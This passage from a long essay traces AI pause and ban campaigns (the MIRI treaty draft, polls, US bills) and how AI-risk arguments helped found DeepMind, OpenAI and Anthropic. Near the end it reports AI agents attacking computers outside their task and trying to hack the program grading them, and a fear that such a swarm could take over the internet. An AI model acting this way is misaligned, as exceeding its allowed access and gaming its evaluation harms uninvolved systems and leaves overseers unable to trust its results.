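The Future of Life Institute's next big appeal went much further, calling on 22 October 2025 for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The prohibition would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development could proceed safely. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists supporters ranging from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but it names no head of a leading laboratory. The number of supporters later passed 134,000.

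Even the statement's signatories described it differently. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and simply required adequate safety measures. But the statement also required public agreement, so a laboratory that met every technical condition could still have to wait.

### MIRI's treaty

The most detailed plan for a halt appeared in November 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the United States and China to lead. They expect the halt to last "potentially decades".

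The limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training would need approval and monitoring above 10²² operations and would be illegal above 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the upper limit to train. Owners of more than 16 top-grade AI chips would have to move them to monitored sites. Sixteen such chips are worth roughly $500,000, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft compares them with the computing equipment of a well-funded university laboratory.

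Much of the proposed treaty's design comes from nuclear arms control. Its inspections draw on the START I treaty on strategic missiles, and its opening article follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The superpowers undid the 1972 launcher limits by putting more warheads on each missile. Scher and colleagues anticipated that better algorithms could similarly let developers build a dangerous model with less computing, so the treaty would also restrict research on algorithms and chips.

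They acknowledge that the world would lose useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and such an extensive monitoring system could help authoritarian governments. They consider all this better than even a 10 percent chance of extinction. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

The treaty also permits members to use cyber or military operations against a site developing superintelligence if sanctions and other pressure fail. Yudkowsky had gone further in a 2023 essay, arguing that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre and should treat preventing extinction by AI as more important than preventing a full nuclear exchange. He and Soares want the threat to be clear enough that nobody has to carry it out.

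This is deterrence, and it has some of the same difficulties as nuclear deterrence. A government must convince others that it would risk a war to destroy a data center, and it must judge correctly what the computers there are doing. The treaty's drafters want restraint in AI, but some would accept a greater risk of war to get it. Yudkowsky and Soares take comfort from eighty years without a large nuclear war, but that comfort is limited because the nuclear powers spent much of that time building more weapons.

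### How many want a halt

Scher and colleagues list several rival responses to the danger. Sorted by what people want done about the most capable AI, the main positions are:

| Position | What should happen | Some who hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Long or permanent halt | Nobody builds superintelligence for decades, or ever | Yudkowsky, Soares, Scher and colleagues |
| Conditional pause | Development stops until it meets stated conditions | Tegmark, Bengio, Hinton |
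| Careful building | Companies continue, with safety work and some regulation | Altman, Hassabis |
| Winning the race safely | The United States or its allies stay ahead of rivals | Aschenbrenner, Amodei |

Altman and Hassabis are placed according to what they do as well as what they sign. Grace belongs between a pause and careful building, since she tentatively answered yes to whether anyone should try to slow AI soon. Another MIRI *Summary* (2026) adds the option, proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*, of countries threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

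Surveys give a rough idea of how common these views are. In late 2023 Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Scher and colleagues report that 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI comes to outperform people at every task. But the researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, and one who thinks the danger is serious may still not want to slow down.

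That survey covered AI researchers in general. People who work on AI safety are more worried, but not all of them want a pause either. When asked about the movement's mistakes, safety experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) commonly said that it had advocated an unhelpful pause, or that it had supported the leading AI companies and so contributed to a race. There was no consensus on either point.

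In February 2026 the organisers of a private meeting for leaders in the field polled 59 of them. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent. Respondents favoured advocacy and policy over technical research when asked which kinds of work most needed more resources. The questions about priorities did not include a pause, but one respondent suggested adding a slowdown or moratorium as a category and giving it much more support. The organisers chose whom to invite, so the poll is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

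The claim that AI risk reasoning mostly recommends restraint is therefore well supported if restraint includes careful building, but the surveys don't establish that most people who fear AI want a pause or a halt. Defining restraint that broadly also makes the claim less useful as a defence, because the head of any frontier laboratory can say that his company builds carefully.

Some AI laboratory staff who believe the danger is extreme have stayed in their jobs. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Common Dreams reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10 percent. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, though his estimate of the danger may be close to Coxon's.

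### What the campaigns obtained

No leading laboratory adopted the six-month pause. GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. By 2025, according to MIRI, developers had trained about 30 models above that level.

Opinion polls were more encouraging for the campaigners. For *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), Verasight asked 1,509 American adults about a proposal to pause work on AI that could beat people at most tasks, and to resume only under tighter rules. Sixty-seven percent favoured it, 16 percent opposed it and the rest were unsure. Verasight first told respondents that some experts had proposed the pause, and did not mention China or any drawbacks. People might answer differently if they had to choose between a pause and an American lead in AI.

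The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) found that most of the national security professionals it surveyed put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global leadership. The Future of Life Institute supported the survey, so sceptics might want another group to repeat it.

Campaigners sometimes claim more than their polls show. The Future of Life Institute found in 2025 that 64 percent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe, and only 5 percent supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His figure appears to count everyone who did not choose unregulated development, including people with no firm opinion.

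Politicians began to propose a halt in 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new regulator had set safety rules (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's Senate office). Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, and noted that OpenAI released a new model, Astra, the same day (*Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). A Data for Progress poll found that 68 percent of likely voters supported the plan, including 63 percent of Republicans.

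The ban might reach further than those voters expected. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include any system that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Most writers would call such a system AGI, and companies could argue for years about whether a particular model met the definition.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three other proposals before Congress that would regulate frontier AI without banning it. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures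 would not take effect for 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Congress had passed none of them by 4 December 2026.

President Trump's administration relied mainly on voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 he ordered a framework under which companies could give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order stated explicitly that it created no licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, described the result as licensing in practice.

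On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Independent audits were among the measures the 2023 letter called for laboratories to arrange during a pause, but the companies agreed to them without pausing.

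It is hard to tell how much of this the campaigns caused. Sanders defended his bill by pointing out that "the very people building this technology" admit it could threaten humanity, so the warnings clearly gave him an argument. But voters also had reasons unrelated to extinction to distrust AI companies. Many objected to data centres near their homes, and Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a separate bill to stop new data centres until Congress passed safeguards covering workers and the environment as well as safety.

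AI development continued, so the campaigners did not get what they asked for. They may still have had an effect, because nobody knows how fast the laboratories would have moved without them. Continued development also doesn't show that the warnings accelerated AI. That claim requires evidence that they made somebody build more or sooner. Musk's change from signatory to competitor is suggestive, but he had helped to found OpenAI years before he signed, so the letter is very unlikely to have given him the idea of building AI.

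In The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*, Yudkowsky calls anything less than an effective treaty shutting AI down "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death". By that standard, the campaigns had achieved nothing by December 2026. Grace would count a much smaller gain, since a one-year delay gives eight billion people another year to solve the problem or change their minds. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to postpone training its next model by at least six weeks might count as a gain by her standard, but only if its competitors did not use the time to catch up.

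## DeepMind and OpenAI: how risk arguments helped found laboratories

DeepMind started in London in 2010 and OpenAI in San Francisco in 2015. Both had founders who said that superhuman AI might destroy humanity, and some of their early money came from people with the same fear. If warnings about AI ever led people to build more of it, or to build it sooner, there should be evidence of this in the history of these two laboratories.

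Grace recalled that many of the people who worried about AI in those years hoped to design a good superintelligence rather than to stop anyone from building one. Starting a careful laboratory was fairly close to what much of the movement then wanted, so the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI were not simply ignoring a plea for restraint.

### DeepMind's first money

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, had been in contact with Yudkowsky for years. In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, the philosopher Émile Torres recounts that Legg contributed to a mailing list Yudkowsky had created in 2001. Its stated topics included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", a hypothetical event in which an AI begins redesigning itself and soon becomes superintelligent. The New Statesman (2025) notes that Yudkowsky, who now wants a worldwide halt, has changed his mind dramatically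 since then.

Legg also wrote on LessWrong, the blog Yudkowsky set up in about 2009. In 2011, a year after helping to found DeepMind, he said there that AGI was his "number 1 risk for this century". He had met his co-founder Demis Hassabis at a lecture on AI safety, as Hassabis's biographer Sebastian Mallaby told Yascha Mounk in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*.

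Legg and Hassabis found their first investor, Peter Thiel, through the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that Yudkowsky had started in 2006 with Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Thiel was also a donor to Yudkowsky's institute, now called MIRI. Legg and Hassabis both spoke at the 2010 summit. Afterwards Hassabis went to Thiel's house and asked for money, and Thiel invested $1.85 million. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* credits Yudkowsky with helping to introduce them to Thiel. Jaan Tallinn, whom Yudkowsky's blog posts had convinced of the danger of AI, invested the following year.

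It is less clear how much the danger influenced Thiel's decision. The summit covered the promise of AGI as well as its perils, and an investor could have left thinking mainly that AGI was possible and that two capable people wanted to build it. Thiel has since said that "regulating AI hastens the antichrist", which is hard to reconcile with a strong fear of AI. Tallinn is a better example of someone who feared the technology and funded it anyway. For DeepMind, Yudkowsky's circle may have mattered more as a way to meet investors than as a source of arguments.

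### Musk, Altman and the fear of Google

The arguments mattered more at OpenAI. In 2014 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, which argued that AI could cause human extinction. Many people in AI safety had preferred to work quietly because they feared publicity would start a race. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* concludes that this fear "wasn't paranoid", since Bostrom's book became a bestseller and partly motivated OpenAI's founding.

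Landau-Taylor puts more weight on a conference that the Future of Life Institute held in 2015. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever, then a researcher at Google, signed an open letter there about the importance of AI safety, and months later both helped found OpenAI. The timing suggests that the conference may have helped bring them together, but they might have worked together without it.

Better evidence came out through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a message Sam Altman sent Musk on 25 May 2015, when Altman ran the start-up funder Y Combinator. Altman had considered whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and decided "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would recruit many of the 50 or so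 best researchers, pay them like start-up employees if it succeeded, and hold the technology for the world through a nonprofit. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

A month later Altman had settled on a mission to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". He and Musk were also planning a letter about regulation. Altman advised waiting until the laboratory was running, then releasing the letter with some remarks about the limits the world needed. Musk agreed to all of it.

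Google worried them partly because it had bought DeepMind in 2014. Musk described another reason in court in 2026. He testified that he had asked Larry Page, Google's co-founder, what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine so long as AI survived, then called him a "speciesist" for caring more about people than about AI. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk gave this insult as the reason OpenAI exists.

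That account is one side's memory of a private conversation, told in a lawsuit years later, but the emails confirm that Musk was afraid. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news. He thought its chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years, and said he had found it far better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them.

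Belfield later warned against almost exactly this state of mind, but Musk's rival was real, unlike those in Belfield's historical cases. DeepMind was openly trying to build AGI and had some of the best researchers in the world. Musk was right about its goal but too pessimistic about how soon it might succeed.

Greg Brockman, another co-founder, drafted an announcement, and Musk told him that $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others didn't provide. The Decoder quotes his testimony that he gave $38 million.

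Open Philanthropy gave almost as much, $30 million, in 2017, and its leader, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The grant can't explain why OpenAI was founded, since the laboratory was already more than a year old, but it helped keep the laboratory going when it had no product to sell. It also gave Open Philanthropy some influence, because Karnofsky's successor on the board, Helen Toner, took part in the failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023.

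### What the trial added

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of betraying its nonprofit mission, and the case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that he told the jury AI "could kill us all". He argued that the only way to prevent this was to keep AI away from anyone trying to make money from it. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) notes that he later acknowledged his own AI company, xAI, is for-profit.

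In a November 2015 email that OpenAI published, Musk had himself suggested "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", meaning an ordinary company alongside a charity. Altman testified that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI and that only a for-profit structure could have raised enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The jury rejected Musk's suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

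In July, Musk came close to calling the founding of OpenAI a mistake, a question the jury did not have to decide. According to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026), he told the editor of The Economist that founding OpenAI had unintentionally accelerated the race he hoped to slow. Musk competes with OpenAI and has a motive to criticise it, but this criticism also applies to him, which makes it more credible than most of what he said in court.

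### "Someone will build it anyway"

Written out in full, the founders' argument is roughly this:

1. Someone will build AGI whether or not we do.
2. Whoever builds it first will have a large influence on whether it turns out well.
3. We would be more careful than whoever would otherwise be first.
4. So we should try to build it first.

Szilard reasoned about Germany in much the same way in 1939. Torres thinks people in the movement also found the third step easy to believe because they considered themselves unusually rational.

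The first step is less secure than it looks. Altman asked whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and he may have been right that nobody could stop it forever. But a founder also needs to know when somebody else would build it. A person can be certain AGI will exist by 2100 and still have a good reason not to help build it in 2030, particularly if nobody yet knows how to make it safe.

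The argument also leaves out the danger that a new competitor adds by making everyone hurry. Suppose that g is the chance of catastrophe if Google builds AGI without a serious rival, and c is the lower chance if a careful laboratory gets there first. Let q be the chance that the careful laboratory wins, and d the extra danger from the race, whoever wins it. The total risk once the new laboratory exists is:

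q(c + d) + (1 − q)(g + d) = g − q(g − c) + d

Founding the laboratory therefore reduces the risk only if d is smaller than q(g − c). If a win by Google would lead to catastrophe 20 percent of the time and a win by the careful laboratory 10 percent of the time, and each is equally likely to win, the race must add less than 5 percentage points of risk. If the careful laboratory has only a one in ten chance of winning, the limit falls to 1 point. These numbers are invented, but Musk did tell OpenAI's staff that they were outmatched. On the day it launched, he said they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin", though he also said he liked the odds.

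Another group can always repeat the argument that it would be safer than the existing laboratories. Mallaby points out that Musk and Altman's early discussions were about being safer than DeepMind, whose founders had met at a safety lecture. The people who later left OpenAI to found Anthropic thought OpenAI wasn't safe enough. If the leader already takes some care, a new laboratory has less to gain from replacing it, and each added competitor gives the others another reason to hurry. Mallaby is fairly forgiving about this. He thinks the founders accepted the risk and went ahead, as people generally do with risky technology.

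The founders did plan some safeguards. In November 2015 Altman proposed bylaws under which the board would have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. The founders also thought that spreading AI widely would help, because many people with similar systems could keep one bad actor in check.

In January 2016, when OpenAI was three weeks old, an outsider wrote to Musk that sharing AI openly might make things worse. If safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough computers build the unsafe kind. Sutskever largely accepted the point, telling Musk, Altman and Brockman that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that for now sharing was good for recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup." The need to hire was already affecting how OpenAI's founders thought about openness.

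The best defence of OpenAI's founders is based on the situation in 2015. If Musk's account of Page is even half true, a part-owner of the leading company didn't much mind human extinction. Its competitors showed little interest in the question. A new laboratory whose founders had at least read about the danger could employ safety researchers, publish their work and support regulation. This defence works only if the laboratory remains more careful than its rivals once it needs billions of dollars from investors.

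### Altman thanks Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, Altman wrote of Yudkowsky, in a post reproduced by Smoking Robot (2023), that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else." Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone respectable would discuss AGI, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". He joked that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize.

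Torres thinks Altman was partly trolling. Altman certainly had a motive, since Yudkowsky was telling everyone that companies like OpenAI would kill them, and Altman's message assigned Yudkowsky part of the responsibility. Altman is a good source on why he started OpenAI, but he knows about DeepMind's funding only second-hand. It is hard to believe that Yudkowsky did "more than anyone else", because the scientists who invented the methods have a better claim.

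The rest of the message fits what he was saying at the time of the founding. In 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In his emails to Musk that year, he discussed Google and DeepMind but never mentioned Yudkowsky or Bostrom. If both men had already absorbed the same argument, though, they had no need to tell each other where it came from.

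Before Altman posted, Yudkowsky had written that OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival" and that nothing else its founders did with their lives would matter much by comparison. He had also stopped expecting anyone to make AI safe in time. TIME (2023) reports that in April 2022 he announced that MIRI's new mission was "Death With Dignity", and then decided to spend his time telling people not to build such systems.

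His anger shows that OpenAI was not what he had wanted, but it doesn't answer Altman's claim about causes. The geologist who asked both countries to leave the clay in the ground would also be furious about the mines. DeepMind is more awkward for him, because he not only wrote essays that other people misused but also helped its founders meet their investor.

Some people close to him accept a good deal of the blame. Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023) quotes a LessWrong post by Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace, who thought the community and its ideas had played "a pretty substantial role" in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and had probably made AI arrive noticeably sooner. They would have felt better about a world without the three companies, though they were quite uncertain. The economist Tyler Cowen, who runs Marginal Revolution, agreed that the influence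 was remarkable and congratulated them on it.

Agreement between people who regret something and people who applaud it is some evidence, though weak. Members of a movement can overestimate its importance out of guilt as easily as out of pride.

### Landau-Taylor's charge

Landau-Taylor's 2025 essay makes the fullest case against effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible by careful reasoning. He adds recruitment to the history of money and ideas. He writes that from 2015 to 2022 the movement's leaders fully backed recruitment for the AI laboratories, inviting their heads to speak and recruit at the movement's conferences. By his account, these efforts found, inspired and sometimes trained a substantial fraction of the laboratories' best researchers. This charge is more damaging than the one about the conversations of 2010 and 2015, because the movement kept helping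 the laboratories recruit for years after it could see what they were doing.

He compares the result to environmentalists who opposed nuclear power and got coal plants instead. He also describes in more detail his 2013 conversations with two leaders of the movement, one of whom then headed MIRI. Both already knew the argument that publicity might start an arms race. Neither tried to show that the benefits of raising awareness would outweigh this risk, or seemed to him especially interested in the question.

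His prediction was only partly right. He and others, like Belfield later, had imagined safety researchers racing to build AGI because they feared a credible foreign project. Instead, American companies competed with each other for profit. This affects how much blame the risk arguments deserve, because companies compete for profit whether or not anyone has warned them about extinction.

Landau-Taylor doesn't share the movement's fears, and he calls the laboratories' work the greatest breakthroughs in AI of his lifetime. He complains that the movement has defeated its own purpose. Torres, who is also hostile to the movement, goes further and finds it plausible that there would probably be no AGI race without it. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, made a similar point more gently in the survey of safety experts. He said that if people worried about climate change had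 founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something had gone wrong.

This is good evidence that people who feared AI helped build the companies. Landau-Taylor implies that no one has accelerated AI more than these people, but he never estimates what Google, Facebook and the universities would have done without them.

### Would AI be years behind?

The claim that DeepMind and OpenAI would not exist without the risk arguments is different from the claim that AI would be years behind without them. Torres conflates the two in writing that DeepMind might not have got off the ground without Yudkowsky's summit, "or at least not when it did". If a company starts two years late, or never starts and another company hires the same people, AI may still progress at nearly the same pace.

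The claim that risk arguments brought the lab into existence is strong for OpenAI. Its founders said in private, before they had anything to sell, that they were starting it because they thought AI was coming and didn't trust Google with it. The claim is weaker for DeepMind. Very few investors would fund an attempt at AGI in 2010, so losing Thiel and Tallinn could have ended the company. But Legg and Hassabis wanted to build AGI before they met Thiel, and money for AI became much easier to find within a few years.

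It became easier because of research that was not motivated by fears of superintelligence. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, trained a neural network on two graphics cards made for video games. Its error rate in the leading image-recognition contest was about 15 percent, compared with about 26 percent for the next best entry. Google already had a deep learning team, and it hired all three men the following year. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design OpenAI used for its GPT models.

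Large companies were also paying heavily for researchers. In February 2016 Brockman sent Musk these examples of annual pay, which *OpenAI Email Archives* preserves:

| Employer | Annual pay |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, new offers | $175,000 plus a $125,000 bonus |
| DeepMind, one offer | $250,000 |
| Apple, typical offers | $550,000 in cash |
| Google, one researcher | $165,000 plus $600,000 in stock |
| Facebook, one researcher | $800,000, much of it in stock |
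| Facebook's AI laboratory, one verbal offer | about $1.25 million |

Mark Zuckerberg, who was paying the highest of these salaries, called Musk's fears "hysterical" a couple of months later. Evidently he could want to hire the people who might build superintelligence without believing in it himself. That September, Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, on terms meant to promote Microsoft's cloud service. Musk testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI in 2015, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He was explaining why the world needed OpenAI, but if he was right, AI was already making good progress without it.

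On the other hand, companies can employ brilliant researchers and still not attempt AGI. Google used deep learning profitably for search, translation and advertising. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI lacked key ideas and was doing "pretty badly with language". A series of increasingly expensive bets on large language models changed this, and people who feared AI made several of them.

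In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj describes two contributions that effective altruists made to AI development. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, both early effective altruists, helped invent the technique of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which turned text predictors into useful assistants. They meant it as a way of aligning AI. A small group that included other effective altruists worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more computing power. Without such predictions, henryaj argues, nobody would have risked hundreds of millions of dollars on one training run.

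The same essay quotes the journalist Karen Hao on GPT-2's successor. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand advanced chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them. Many colleagues doubted that this would work, and some wanted to grow more gradually. Henryaj admits that all this might have happened anyway, but thinks it isn't obvious that anyone else was spending, or wanted to spend, millions on training language models.

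A rough calculation shows how much such boldness could matter. Suppose one laboratory spends k times as much on a training run as any cautious company would, and the cost of that run halves every h years. If the cautious company never raises its budget, it can afford the same run after a delay of:

T = h × log₂ k

If the bold laboratory spends ten times as much and costs halve every two years, the delay is about six and a half years. If better algorithms also cut costs, so that they halve every year, the delay is a little over three years. These figures are invented too, and they probably exaggerate the delay, because companies raise their budgets. Google, Microsoft and Facebook could each have spent ten times as much whenever a smaller model looked profitable.

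A late start might also have led to faster progress afterwards. By the time somebody noticed that bigger language models worked, chips would have been cheaper and the largest companies richer, so those companies could have developed several generations of models quickly. An early delay of three years might then have shrunk to one by 2026. The companies building these models might also have employed fewer people who had ever thought about extinction, and this is the main reason to doubt that a world without these laboratories would have been safer.

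The effects of DeepMind and OpenAI cannot simply be added together, because Musk and Altman founded OpenAI largely out of fear of Google and its new laboratory, DeepMind. If Yudkowsky's circle made DeepMind possible, it also helped cause the fear that led to OpenAI. Without DeepMind, Google would still have been the leading company in deep learning, but Musk might have found it much less alarming.

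Without the arguments about AI risk, OpenAI very probably would not exist, and DeepMind might have started later or with less money. A delay to AI of several months to a few years seems more plausible than no delay. A ten-year delay is much harder to believe, because several rich companies would have had to ignore larger language models for a decade while the cost of trying one kept falling.

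## Anthropic: a company founded on caution that builds frontier models

Anthropic's founders helped speed up AI before they started a company to make it safer. Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research and helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to the introduction to an interview that The Singju Post (2025) transcribed. At OpenAI, he pushed for much larger language models than many colleagues wanted. Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan and Benjamin Mann worked on the GPT models with him and founded Anthropic with him in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, who had invested in DeepMind despite fearing AI, led Anthropic's first funding round, of $124 million.

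Without Anthropic, its founders would probably have kept building large language models at OpenAI or elsewhere. By leaving, they gained control of their work and gave OpenAI a competitor that understood its methods. Anthropic's effect therefore depends on whether AI is safer with them running a separate laboratory, and whether the added competition has led AI companies to work faster.

### Why safety researchers might need the best models

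Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) said the company expected AI to matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and wasn't confident this would go well. Nobody knew how to train very capable systems to behave reliably. Anthropic argued that safety researchers need large models to solve this problem, for two reasons. Some dangers, such as deliberate deception, may appear only in systems close to human ability. And some promising safety methods, such as having one model criticise another's answers, work only when the models are good enough.

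Anthropic acknowledged that this put it in a difficult position, since safety research that needs powerful models can hasten the dangers it is meant to prevent. It also described a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can make very capable AI safe, and said its job would then be to warn the world and help stop dangerous systems from being built.

The other half of the argument concerns influence. Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, summarises it as a claim that careful laboratories must compete at the frontier or less careful ones will set it. A leading company can hire the best alignment researchers, and politicians listen to it. Rivals may also copy its practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top" and describes how it works in recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned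 down. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice soon afterwards.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this tactic but notes that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices whether or not they care about them, so rivals may get a false idea of what recruits want. Andy Matuschak, in notes titled *Anthropic*, had a more basic complaint, that the 2023 essay did not discuss the enormous incentives founders, investors and employees would have to accelerate, or how Anthropic's actions would affect other laboratories.

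The argument about research also doesn't support everything the company has done. A safety researcher needs a model capable enough to show the dangerous behaviour, and that model may be a few months behind the best one. Amodei concedes that the race to the top still works to some extent, though less powerfully, when a company is behind, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

Amodei's later writing fits poorly with the case for founding Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were incapable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He compared slowing down to study their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, the frontier models that Anthropic built in its first two years can't have taught it much about the dangers it feared most.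 He could reasonably reply that a laboratory has to exist, with good researchers and enough computers, before the models worth studying arrive. But that is an argument for preparing for later models, and it gives little support to the claim that safety research already needed frontier models.

### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. It used the model for safety research and, as henryaj notes, offered it only as a private preview before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anthropic opened Claude to the public in March 2023, explaining that its model was no longer as far ahead of what people could already use.

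By holding Claude back, Anthropic gave up the chance to have the world's first famous chatbot. This could have delayed the public race by at most about half a year, the time between Claude's training and ChatGPT's release, and perhaps less. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had heard rumours of an Anthropic chatbot when they told their staff to launch one within weeks. If that account is right, a model that Anthropic was withholding still helped to start the commercial race, because a competitor knew about it.

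The company withheld a model again in April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at breaking into computer systems, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. The decision was also excellent publicity. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The delay gave defenders about two months, which is useful if they repair their software in time, but a delayed release is weak evidence of how fast development is moving.

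### A promise to pause, and its removal

Anthropic's most ambitious restraint was its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. It set out safety levels loosely modelled on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level required stronger security and stronger safeguards against misuse than the one below. If a model was about to reach a level the company wasn't ready for, Anthropic promised to pause training until it was ready.

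OpenAI published its own version, the Preparedness Framework, three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. This is the best evidence that other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices, but it isn't conclusive, because the evaluation group now called METR had helped develop the idea and was urging the whole industry to adopt it. These versions could also be weaker than Anthropic's. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

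In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It has since argued that a pause by one laboratory would achieve little because it "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider public deliberation that is missing. Stephen Downes quotes the passage in his commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

This reason was already available in 2023, because Anthropic had serious competitors when it made the promise. The promise was meant to bind the company at the point when stopping would be expensive. By 2026 its models were more capable and its competitors were close behind, so that point was much nearer. A defender can say that the company learned from experience that its rivals would not make equally strict promises. If so, the race to the top failed on the practice that mattered most, and Anthropic moved towards its competitors' position.

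Anthropic could still slow down voluntarily after the removal, but outsiders had a harder time predicting or checking such decisions. When the company made some temporary changes of pace in the summer of 2026, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that they were a good first step but the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April.

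### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In his first essay on slowing down, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

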